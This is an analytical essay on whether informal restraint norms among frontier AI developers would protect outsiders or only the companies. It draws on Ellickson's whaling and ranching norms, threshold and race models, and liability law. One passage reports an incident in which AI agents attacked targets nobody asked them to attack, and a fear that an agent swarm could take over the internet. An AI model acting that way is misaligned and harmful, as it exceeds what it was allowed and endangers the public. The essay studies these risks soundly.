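# Whether norms among frontier AI developers would serve the public or only insiders

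## The claim that close-knit groups make norms for their own members

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers and the heads of all three companies have warned that such models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large harm such as mass deaths or loss of control over AI systems. Most of that harm would fall on outsiders, the people who are affected by the companies' conduct but have no say in it.

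Developers could reduce the risk by restraining each other. A norm is an informal rule that members of a group enforce on each other without courts or police. A restraint norm among developers would be a shared expectation that each will test, delay, limit or withhold what it could profitably build or release. Such a norm might make outsiders safer, but it might also give a few large companies a respectable way to protect their position. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on how groups develop norms. Legal scholars have debated that for decades, mostly using ranchers and whalers as examples.

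The pessimistic view goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises, because whoever keeps a promise first cannot be sure the other side will do the same. Applied to dangerous AI, the argument is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, who build the dangerous system anyway. Every company can foresee this, so none slows down, even if all would prefer that everyone did. On this view, only an authority with the power to inspect and punish all of them can get them to slow down.

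Legal centralism is the view that the state alone creates enforceable rights. The Yale law professor Robert Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, counted Hobbes among its adherents and set out to refute it. His evidence came from whalers, who hunted on the high seas, far from any court, and still settled who owned which whale. If he was right, a handful of AI companies might keep order among themselves without Hobbes's sovereign. But Ellickson claimed only that the rules such groups make are good for the people who make them, and he ended his article with a warning about their effect on everyone else.

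The frontier developers partly resemble Ellickson's whalers. He calls a group close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give each of them the power and the information to exercise informal control over the others. The developers are few, and they expect to compete for years. Their researchers read each other's work and move between companies; former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The companies can also hurt each other a little, through public criticism, by refusing to cooperate, or by hiring away staff who dislike what their employer has done. They fit the definition less well on information, because a company can try out a rival's model on the day of its release but cannot watch the rival's training runs or examine what it has built and not released. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek share fewer of these ties, and the others have less power over them. The companies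 have made some public promises about safety, but a promise becomes a norm only when the other members punish whoever breaks it.

### Whose costs count

Ellickson proposed that people in a close-knit group will tend to develop wealth-maximizing norms "for the ordinary run of problems". In his sense, a norm is wealth-maximizing when it minimizes the sum of two costs to the members. Transaction costs are the time and trouble that members spend on negotiating, watching each other and settling arguments. Deadweight losses are gains that nobody gets because the rule discouraged someone from doing worthwhile work. The sum is "objective", so it covers real costs and not how strongly anybody feels about them.

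In symbols, let T be the transaction costs and D the deadweight losses that member *i* bears under a rule *r*. The group tends to settle on the rule with the lowest value of

C(r) = Σ [Tᵢ(r) + Dᵢ(r)], added up over all members *i*.

The index *i* covers only the group's members. A full account of what the rule costs the world would add a term, E(r), for the externality, which is the cost (or benefit) that falls on people who had no say. Suppose one rule costs the members 10 and outsiders 100, while another costs the members 12 and outsiders nothing. The second has a far lower total cost, but the hypothesis predicts the first. This requires no malice, since the members are solving their own problem and nobody in the conversation has a reason to mention the cost to outsiders.

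Two other features of the hypothesis matter for AI. It adds up costs across the whole membership, so it allows for a norm that hurts some members if the others gain more. It also covers ordinary, recurring problems, which give a group plenty of practice. Ellickson speaks of "low-level" property rights. A rare disaster that nobody has yet experienced is well outside the range of his evidence.

In the book that followed, *Order Without Law*, he replaced the article's "wealth" with "welfare" and applied the idea to cattle in Shasta County, California. *The Irrelevance of Law*, the economist David Friedman's review of the book in Reason, describes how members enforce such rules. The law in some parts of the county makes ranchers pay for damage by stray cattle, and in other parts leaves farmers to fence the animals out. Neighbours ignored the difference and almost never sued. They expected a rancher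 in either area to apologize, fetch the animal and make good any serious damage. If a rancher refused, the victim spread the word. If gossip failed, the victim might drive the cattle somewhere far away and inconvenient, or in extreme cases injure them.

The outcome in that example looks benign because all the parties are neighbours. The farmer who loses his tomatoes belongs to the same group as the rancher, so the group takes his loss into account. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field, report that Ellickson and the economist Robert Cooter are both optimistic about norms that affect only a group's members. Both are pessimistic about norms between groups, because nobody has an incentive to consider the effects on the other group. They therefore do not expect a close-knit group to look after outsiders of its own accord.

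### Who owns a harpooned whale

Between about 1750 and 1870, whales were a valuable source of oil and bone. Judges in two American court cases of the period recorded single whales worth $2,350 and $3,000, when the average family in the United States earned $600 to $800 a year. One crew might harpoon a whale and lose it, and a second crew might then kill it. Or a crew might kill a whale, lose the carcass in a storm and later find it tied alongside another ship. Vessels from several nations hunted the same waters, and a voyage could last three years or more.

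The whalers were less scattered than this suggests. Nantucket, a small island where most families had intermarried, was home to over half of the New England whaling fleet in 1774. By 1857 half the whaling ships in the United States berthed at New Bedford, where many Nantucketers had moved. Nantucketers also took their customs abroad, and 149 of them had commanded British whaling ships by 1812. When two whaling ships met at sea, their officers often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which they traded news, letters and supplies. A captain who cheated another could expect people at home to hear about it.

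Ellickson starts with rules that the whalers could have adopted but did not. One would have given the whale to whoever held the carcass. That rule is easy to apply, but a crew could wait while others did the dangerous work, then attach a stronger line and tow the whale away. Before long few crews would want to go first. Another rule would have given the whale to the crew that killed it. Crews would then argue over which wound was fatal, and they would have little reason to wound a whale that another ship might finish off or to pick up a dead one adrift. A third would have given the whale to the first ship to lower a boat. This would have sent boats into the water too early, sometimes from the ship least able to make the catch. A right for the first crew with a "reasonable prospect" of capture gives better incentives than any of these, but crews would argue after every hunt about what was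 reasonable.

Before 1800, British whalers in the Greenland fishery followed a rule known as fast-fish, loose-fish. A crew owned a whale, dead or alive, as long as a line connected it to their boat. Once the whale broke free, anyone could take it. The whalers there hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, and which seldom capsized the boat or snapped the line. The crew that sank the first harpoon, the hardest part of the hunt, therefore usually kept the whale. The rule also left little to dispute, since a line is normally either attached or not. It even worked for whales that sank. Right whales often sink soon after they die, and the crew then has to cut the line. The carcass bloats and rises a few days later, when the crew may be far away. The rule let whoever found the carcass keep it, so the oil did not go to waste.

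Sperm whales, by contrast, swim faster, dive deeper and fight, so crews often lost the line or had to cut it to save the boat. Some New England crews tied the harpoon line to a drogue instead of the boat. The drogue, a float about two feet square, tired the whale and marked its position. Under the Greenland rule, these crews would have had no claim to the whale. Whalers in fisheries where sperm whales predominated therefore tended to use another rule, called iron-holds-the-whale. It gave the exclusive right to the whale to the crew that first harpooned it, as long as that crew stayed in fresh pursuit. In some places, the crew also had to claim the whale before another ship began to strip the blubber.

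Sperm whales also travel in schools, so crews profited most by striking as many as possible without stopping to secure each one. A related custom made this possible by letting a crew plant a waif, a pole with a small flag, in a dead whale and come back for it later. These rules left more room for argument than the Greenland rule did, because somebody had to judge whether a pursuit was fresh or a crew had been away too long. On Ellickson's account, whalers accepted the extra quarrels where the extra catch outweighed them, and kept the simpler rule off Greenland, where it did not.

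Elsewhere the custom was to share. Around the Galápagos Islands, the crew that had put a drogue on a sperm whale split the carcass equally with the crew that caught it. This let the first ship to reach a large school attach drogues as fast as possible and leave the killing to later arrivals. In the late nineteenth century, whalers on Cape Cod shot finback whales from a distance with explosive lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later. Custom gave the carcass to the shooter, who owed a small reward to whoever found it on the beach.

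The Cape Cod custom gave finders something even though they were not whalers, presumably because the whalers needed them to report carcasses that would otherwise rot on the sand. Ellickson adds that whalers and beachcombers on the Cape belonged to the same small community, which gave the whalers some control over the finders. So a group's norms may well benefit people outside the trade if those people have something to offer the group or can make trouble for it. Most of the people whom a catastrophic AI failure would harm have nothing to offer AI developers and no way to make trouble for them.

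Ellickson admits that explanations made after the event risk being too neat. His reasoning would suggest one rule for right whales and another for sperm whales, wherever ships met them, but the actual rules varied by fishery. He suggests that separate rules for dozens of species would have been too much trouble, so whalers in each fishery used the rule that best suited its most valuable species. This is plausible, but one can nearly always adjust a theory in this way to fit the facts.

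### Why the whalers did not spare the whales

All of these rules made whalers better at killing whales. Whalers emptied one fishery after another and had to sail to ever more remote seas. A limit on the catch, or a ban on taking young or female whales, might have kept up the stocks, but whalers never agreed on such a rule, even though they had worked out a finder's fee for stranded finbacks.

Ellickson gives two reasons why the whalers' norms did not limit catches. The first is that a quota would have required a scientific understanding of how whales breed, and someone to monitor catches around the world. A formal trade association or a legal system would probably have done this better than gossip and gams (social visits between ships at sea), so whalers who saw the danger of overhunting could reasonably leave it out of their norms. The second is that the New Englanders may have feared that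 mariners from the American South, Japan or elsewhere would enter the trade and prove impossible to control. These newcomers might take any whales the New Englanders left. The best plan for the New Englanders, though not for the world, was perhaps to catch as many whales as possible before anyone else arrived. Ellickson therefore closes by warning that norms which enrich a group's members may impoverish outsiders by more than the members gain.

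Friedman adds that some norms can start between two people and spread. Any two captains benefit from agreeing on how to treat a whale that one harpoons and the other brings in, and others can copy them. A catch limit does not spread this way, because if only two captains spare whales, other ships kill those whales and the two gain nothing. In Reason, he therefore predicts that a norm will not arise, however efficient, if its benefits depend on everyone following it.

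A restraint norm among AI developers looks more like the catch limit than like the rules of capture. Each company would have to do less than it could, and much of the benefit disappears if one capable company refuses. The comparison is not exact, because a developer that tests its own model carefully makes that model safer whatever the others do. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, while the American whaling fleet alone had over 700 ships at its peak, around 1846. A small group can negotiate all at once, without waiting for a custom to spread from pairs of members. Still, the whalers' success with rules of capture is weak evidence that AI companies would succeed with a norm of restraint, which is harder to sustain.

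Deal (2010), in *Laws of Honour*, later examined the surviving evidence on disputes at sea and concluded that whaling never had a single property law. Captains worked with a few vague and sometimes contradictory maxims, which even experienced men often understood poorly. They settled quarrels by haggling, peer pressure and physical intimidation, or asked other captains nearby to arbitrate. One British captain spoke of "laws of honour". The tidy rules came largely from the courts. Judges wanted a settled custom that favoured no nation's law over another's, so they ruled that one existed, but whalemen mostly ignored these rulings.

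This weakens Ellickson's argument somewhat, because court reports were his best source for the rules. If judges supplied some of the rules' precision, they were partly responsible for how closely each rule fit its fishery, and it is less convincing that whalers chose the least wasteful rule for each sea. The broader claim holds up fairly well, since loose norms can serve insiders as well as precise ones. Deal agrees that the whalemen were a close-knit community, that they avoided violence and lawsuits with remarkable success, and that their aim was to get the most oil and bone out of the hunt.

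Deal disagrees with Ellickson about why the whales were lost. Until about 1850, Deal writes, whalemen generally believed that whales could not die out, so they saw no need to limit the catch. By the time they recognized how badly they had depleted the stocks, coal oil and petroleum had taken over the market, and there was no point in preserving whales for a dying trade. This account makes a deliberate race against Japan and the American South unlikely, though Ellickson offered that only as a possibility. It fits better with Ellickson's remark that whalers lacked the science, since they could hardly have taken into account a danger they did not believe in.

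Over-whaling harmed both the whalers themselves and people outside the group. The whalers had to make longer voyages to more distant waters. This harm was a failure by the members to look after their own future rather than an externality, and on the most confident reading of Ellickson's hypothesis, they should have avoided it. The outsiders harmed were mariners who might have entered the trade later and anyone in later generations who would have valued living whales. Writers who cite over-whaling as proof that close-knit groups sacrifice outsiders tend to conflate the two kinds of harm. In Ellickson's "quick kill" version, the members did well while outsiders were harmed. In Deal's version, the members first misjudged their own interest and then, once petroleum had arrived, no longer had one to protect.

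Better evidence may lead developers to change course if they underestimate a danger to themselves, but it will not sway those who already understand that most of the danger falls on other people.

American whalers had kept their disputes over ownership at sea out of court for more than a century, but as the trade declined, a few began to sue each other. The five reported cases all came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and nearly all concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862. In two of them, both sides came from New Bedford, the center of the whaling community. Ellickson suggests that these whalers saw that their dealings with each other would soon end and decided they could get away with cheating.

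McAdams and Rasmusen explain the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, because a player who betrays the other will face retaliation. But if they know which round is the last, they will betray each other in that round, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, cooperation can last until near the end as long as each player suspects the other might be someone who cooperates until betrayed. An AI company that believed it was about to gain a permanent lead over its rivals would be in something like a last round. It would have the least reason to fear retaliation from them when its conduct mattered most to everyone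 else.

### Two laboratory tests

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, recreated the whaling case as an experiment with 144 undergraduates in 24 groups of six. The students moved stick figures around a screen and threw "lines" at moving circles, each worth a dollar. They played 26 three-minute periods. They hunted for half of each period, and in the other half they could chat, buy more lines and transfer money or circles to each other. For the first 13 periods they played in pairs, with four circles to catch. The pairs then merged into a group of six, with ten circles.

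The experimenters gave the students no rules of ownership, but they made fighting expensive. If *m* players caught the same circle, each received 1/*m*² of its value. Two players who caught a $1 circle therefore got 25 cents each and 50 cents was lost, while three got 11 cents each and 67 cents was lost. A group that found a way to respect first claims would earn much more than one that did not. Some groups hunted "right whales", which were caught on the first strike 75% of the time, and others hunted "sperm whales", which moved 50% faster and were caught on the first strike only 25% of the time.

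The whaling theory implies that different prey produce different rules, so the two sorts of group should have ended up with different customs. Wilson and colleagues found that the change of prey was not enough. The members also had to be "civil minded", a condition the researchers take from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. This supports the part of Ellickson's theory that concerns the group and weakens the part in which costs alone determine the rule. The finding has no bearing on depletion, because the experimenters designed the circles to come back in full every period. The experiment also included no outsiders whom the hunters could hurt.

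*Insiders, Outsiders, and the Adaptability of Informal Rules to Ecological Shocks* (Kimbrough and Wilson, 2013) does include outsiders. Its subjects also had to rely on informal rules of property and exchange. The experimenters then imposed an ecological shock, a change in the subjects' environment, to see who would adapt. Geography gave rise to what Kimbrough and Wilson call "tribal sentiments", which impeded adaptation. The measured sociability of individuals and groups partly explained which ones adapted. Inequality also fell as wealth and sociability rose.

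The paper is about why some societies collapse when their environment changes and others do not. Historical records are little help with this question because they contain no trace of people's sense of "us" and "them". The result suggests that this sense can make informal rules fail, because it can stop people from extending their rules to a neighbouring group even when changed conditions give them good reason to. This is narrower than the claim that insiders willingly push their burdens onto outsiders. AI developers work in conditions that change every few months, and their sharpest division, between American and Chinese companies, is partly geographical.

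### Norms that fail their own makers

Although the groups discussed so far did well for themselves, apart from depleting the whales, the legal scholar Eric Posner (1996) doubts in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* that close-knit groups generally do. He points out that the usual hypothesis makes the generous assumptions that members are well informed and similarly endowed and that their cooperation harms nobody else. He argues that under many plausible conditions a close-knit group's norms will be inefficient for the group itself, meaning that its members fail to gain all they could by acting together.

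Posner names three causes: unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. The way norms form underlies all three. Nobody enacts them; people see some behaviour, approve or disapprove more or less spontaneously, and treat the person accordingly. The "rule" is a later description of many such reactions, so changing it requires a large number of people to start reacting differently at about the same time. A legislature consists of a few people who meet constantly and can set up committees to study a problem. Posner argues that this makes it a more effective rule-maker than a diffuse group, though a less responsive one.

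An example in Anomaly and Brennan's *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law* shows how a group can keep a custom that leaves every member worse off. Odin and Thor must dispose of animal carcasses, and each does best by using the same method as the other. If both bury the carcasses, Odin's payoff is 35 and Thor's is 30. If both burn them, Odin's is 20 and Thor's is 25. Suppose that burning has become the custom. If either man alone switches to burying, his payoff falls to 10, so neither switches, and their combined payoff stays at 45 instead of rising to 65.

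Moral feeling can hold such a custom in place. As McAdams and Rasmusen explain, people learn many norms in childhood and feel guilty when they break them. Such norms are often simpler than the best rule, and they are hard to change when circumstances change. Staff at AI companies did not learn their professional norms in childhood, so guilt probably enforces those norms less strongly. Unequal information looks like the greater difficulty. Each company knows far more about its own unreleased models than its rivals do, so violations can go undetected and unpunished.

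The best reply to all this is to compare norms with laws. McAdams and Rasmusen grant that norms can be inefficient, but point out that laws may be no better. They argue that norms go wrong without anybody intending it, while the inefficiency of law is often "purposeful", by which they mean, roughly, that lobbyists bring it about. The choice, they say, depends on which does more harm. Posner himself gives the standard account of how lobbying succeeds. A small group with a lot to gain from a statute will pay to get it, while each member of the public loses less from the statute than it would cost to fight it, and so does nothing. Five AI companies could shape a law in their favour this way. Anyone who prefers a regulator to the developers' own norms therefore has to show that a real regulator, rather than an ideal one, would do better.

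The reply is good when the question is what is best for the members, but weaker when the question is about outsiders. Posner's own comparison of norms with legislation shows why. He says legislators bind everyone in their jurisdiction, though most of those people have no direct hand in writing the law. He considers norms more responsive because everyone helps make the norms that affect them, by approving or disapproving of others and treating them accordingly. That was true of ranchers in Shasta County and nearly true of whaling captains, but it is not true of a norm among a few AI companies about how much risk to run. Such a norm would affect nearly everyone, and hardly any of those people could make a developer feel their disapproval, whereas voters can at least remove a legislator.

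## When members' own interest also protects outsiders

Outsiders may not need power over AI developers if the developers face the same danger. An AI system that escaped human control, or that helped someone start a pandemic, could kill the people who run AI companies or ruin the companies. On Ellickson's hypothesis, the group would take into account the harm such a catastrophe would do to its own members, so it would have a reason to prevent one. Its efforts would also protect outsiders, who would not have to give anything in return.

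Some developers reason in much this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic sells its products over the internet, so it would suffer along with everyone else.

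The overlap between members' interests and outsiders' is probably the best reason to expect that restraint among developers would help outsiders. The strength of this reason depends on how much of the harm would fall on members, compared with how much of the burden of restraint would.

### The risk at which members would act

Suppose the frontier developers, with their owners and staff, decide as one group whether to adopt a restraint norm. Restraint costs these members B in lost profit. It costs outsiders S in benefits that AI would have brought them, such as earlier medicines. It removes a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost the members M and everyone together, members included, L. Restraint may also put less on the market and so raise prices. Call the extra money that members collect from customers in this way R. Then

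members gain from restraint if pM > B − R, and

the public as a whole gains from restraint if pL > B + S.

R cancels out in the second line because customers lose exactly what the members gain. Rearranging shows that the members would choose restraint if the risk exceeded (B − R)/M, and the public would if it exceeded (B + S)/L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that B is $100 billion, S is $400 billion, M is $2 trillion, L is $200 trillion and R is zero. The members will restrain themselves if doing so removes a risk above 5%, while the public would want them to do so if it removes a risk above 0.25%. The members' threshold is 20 times as high because they pay a fifth of the cost of restraint but would suffer only a hundredth of the harm.

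When the risk is between the two thresholds, the members do too little. At a 2% risk, restraint would save the members an expected $40 billion but cost them $100 billion, so they refuse, even though it would save the public an expected $4 trillion at a cost of $500 billion. They can refuse without being reckless about their own safety, and every one of them may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe.

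Higher prices change the result quickly. With R at $90 billion, restraint costs the members $10 billion on balance, and their threshold falls to 0.5%. At $95 billion, their threshold happens to equal the public's. At $100 billion, restraint costs them nothing on balance, so they have no reason to refuse it even if there is no risk. Above that, they profit from it. If R is $120 billion and there is no risk, the members gain $20 billion while the public as a whole loses $500 billion.

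So the group can make two opposite errors, and the prospect of higher prices makes one less likely but the other more likely. R is plausible. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and such agreements usually raise prices. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the model that means a low B, which a company would want whether it cared about the danger or about its margins. An outsider who sees the companies slow down cannot tell from that alone which error, if either, they are making.

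The members may also care about other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, often treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Suppose that members give outsiders' gains and losses 1% of the weight they give their own, and that R is again zero. By their own reckoning, restraint now costs them $104 billion and the catastrophe $3.98 trillion, so their threshold falls from 5% to about 2.6%. With a weight of 10%, it falls to about 0.64%. A little concern for others has a large effect because the catastrophe would harm outsiders so much, but even at 10% the members' threshold is more than twice the public's.

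### What the members' own lives are worth to them

These results depend on the invented figures, and some plausible changes to them would favour the developers. If AI's benefits go overwhelmingly to outsiders, as the companies often say, S might be far larger than $400 billion. If S were $9.9 trillion, the public's threshold would also be 5%, because the members would bear a hundredth of both the cost and the harm. If S were larger still, developers acting in their own interest would be too cautious.

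A more common objection is that M is too low, since no sum of money would compensate the members for their own deaths. But economists put a price on small risks of death by asking what people pay to avoid them. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses a value of $10 million per life, which implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. People who cared only about themselves would therefore want a good deal of caution.

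But the same price applies to everyone else's life. If the group has 20,000 members, their lives add $200 billion to M and lower their threshold from 5% to about 4.5%. If the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, L rises to $80,000 trillion and the public's threshold falls to about 1 in 160,000. (People in poor countries could not pay at that rate, but it is hard to see why their lives should count for less here.) The gap between the members' threshold and the public's is therefore widest when the catastrophe would kill everyone, including the members.

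Adding up the members also hides differences among them. An engineer who values her life at $10 million and would lose $50,000 if her employer slowed down should want it to slow down if the risk is above 0.5%. For a founder who would give his entire $20 billion fortune to stay alive and would lose $1 billion from a slowdown, the threshold is 5%. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that staff may want more caution than the people with the most to gain.

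Wanting to save lives can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who expects such cures may think that delay threatens his own life and his family's. He could rationally accept more risk than the value of his company alone would justify. For the same reason, so could many outsiders who are old or ill.

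The members also act on the risk as they see it. Askell and colleagues warn that a company overconfident about its system may invest too little in reducing the danger. And p is only the part of the risk that restraint removes, so the same sacrifice yields a smaller p if developers outside the group carry on. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". In that case p would be negative, and nobody should want the norm.

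### Why each company does worse than the group

The largest simplification is that the members decide as one. Suppose instead that there are five equal companies, each responsible for a fifth of the danger, and one considers restraining itself alone. Restraint costs it $20 billion, its share of B. It removes only a fifth of the risk and would bear only a fifth of the members' loss, so its expected saving is p × $2 trillion ÷ 25, or p × $80 billion. It will restrain itself only if the risk exceeds 25%, five times the group's threshold. If it also loses $20 billion of business to its rivals, the threshold rises to 50%.

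Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is one case. In their sense, companies cooperate when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety and defect when they fall short of it. They can cooperate in this way while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues add that such problems are not always bad for the public, since customers benefit when companies fail to cooperate and a price war follows. A race to cut corners on safety is different when it leaves safety below both what the companies would prefer and what is best for society. In the threshold model, this happens when the risk is above the group's threshold but below each company's own, and a norm would then serve both members and outsiders.

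"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that a company is more likely to cooperate when it trusts others to do so, gains a lot if all cooperate, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, and loses a lot if nobody cooperates. The paper calls the last factor "Shared Downside", which is the formal version of the claim that a catastrophe would hit the developers too. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a company gets 10 if both it and its rival cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 8 if it defects alone and 4 if both defect. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If mutual defection becomes more dangerous, so that it is worth only 1, the likelihood only has to exceed one-third. A shared danger therefore makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't guarantee it.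 If defecting alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by defecting in a single round, however much it trusted its rival.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), shows how badly a race can turn out even when disaster is the worst outcome for every competitor. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

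Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at

s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more.

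At the race's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choices. When μ, the importance of skill, is 1 and enmity is full, a race between two teams carries a 50% risk of disaster and a race between five carries an 80% risk. Halving enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A higher μ always makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams or agreeing to leave the equilibrium together.

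They also found that information increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and to the same level if they learn each other's. This may not hold for developers who keep watch on one another and can respond to what they see. The teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot reward or punish a rival, which makes them more like strangers than a close-knit group.

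The model also assumes a single race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research. There is some evidence that people behave as the race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. The experimental game involved no real catastrophe, so it provides little evidence of how much a shared danger would restrain people.

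*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though the danger gives reaching AGI a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that if others are racing, a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Because a catastrophe would hit everyone, each firm has a reason to join the race, but also a selfish reason to want common rules.

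### When rivals can respond to each other

The outlook is better when firms deal with each other repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms lose nothing else in a disaster, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

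A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety. If the rate of disaster is below this difference (strictly, an "effective" rate that allows for the danger growing as the race goes on), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two thresholds, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

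A norm would matter most in that middle range, because both firms prefer mutual restraint there but neither can get it by slowing down alone. A shared expectation of restraint, backed by the threat of going back to racing, could keep both firms restrained. Fudenberg and Koh find that this becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival finds out. Mutual restraint then lasts in the middle range only if the lag between building a model and deploying it is short enough. Information helps in this case, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, because these firms can act on what they learn. This result is therefore more relevant to a norm that depends on punishment.

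When the risk of disaster is low, the companies' interests diverge from the public's. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow ten percentage points a year faster if they raced than if they both held back. If the yearly risk of disaster were constant, they would prefer to race whenever it was below 10%. Racing would then be the better outcome for both firms, so choosing it would not be a failure to cooperate. A risk low enough for the firms to accept could still be terrible for outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

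Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a single lab's incentive to slow down with the group's. In the model, three labs race through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Gan calculates how much one more month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a lab accepted it. Labs that set a common speed would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points. When each lab counts only its third of the danger, the required cut triples to 0.75 points. Competition for commercial leadership raises it to 8.3 points.

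In Gan's main scenario, racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time, compared with 6% if a common rule binds all three labs. If one lab adopts the same slow pace alone, the risk falls only to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule achieves. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario. If the assumed risk is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%.

This result is encouraging about what developers could do in their own interest if they could bind each other. That is partly because Gan does not count the labs' revenue from customers during the period towards their payoff, so a delay of several years reduces that payoff only slightly. If the labs would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk only to 47%. Gan also says that the labs' joint optimum is not society's, because it leaves out the benefits to consumers and losses beyond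 the labs' own stakes.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability law is the usual way to make a company count harm to other people. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, each company's share of M would rise towards the full loss. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails for very large harms. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can lose only $30,000 either way. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

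A hypothetical AI company with assets of $150 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to society. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the precaution would save this company only 1% of $150 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the company would not take it. Shavell found that a negligence rule works somewhat better, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Under that rule, this company would take the precaution, because avoiding the whole 2% chance of losing its $150 billion is worth $3 billion. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and that may be far from clear for new AI systems.

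Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may reasonably buy none. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful when insurers cannot. Either requirement may also shut out firms with few assets. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers set up a jointly owned mutual insurer and use it to police each other. Developers would at least understand the precautions better than an ordinary insurer would.

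In the threshold example, the $2 trillion that members stand to lose may already be everything their companies are worth. If so, the prospect of a judgment for the other $198 trillion would not deter them further. Liability is therefore most effective for harms that a company could survive paying for.

### Which harms a norm would cover

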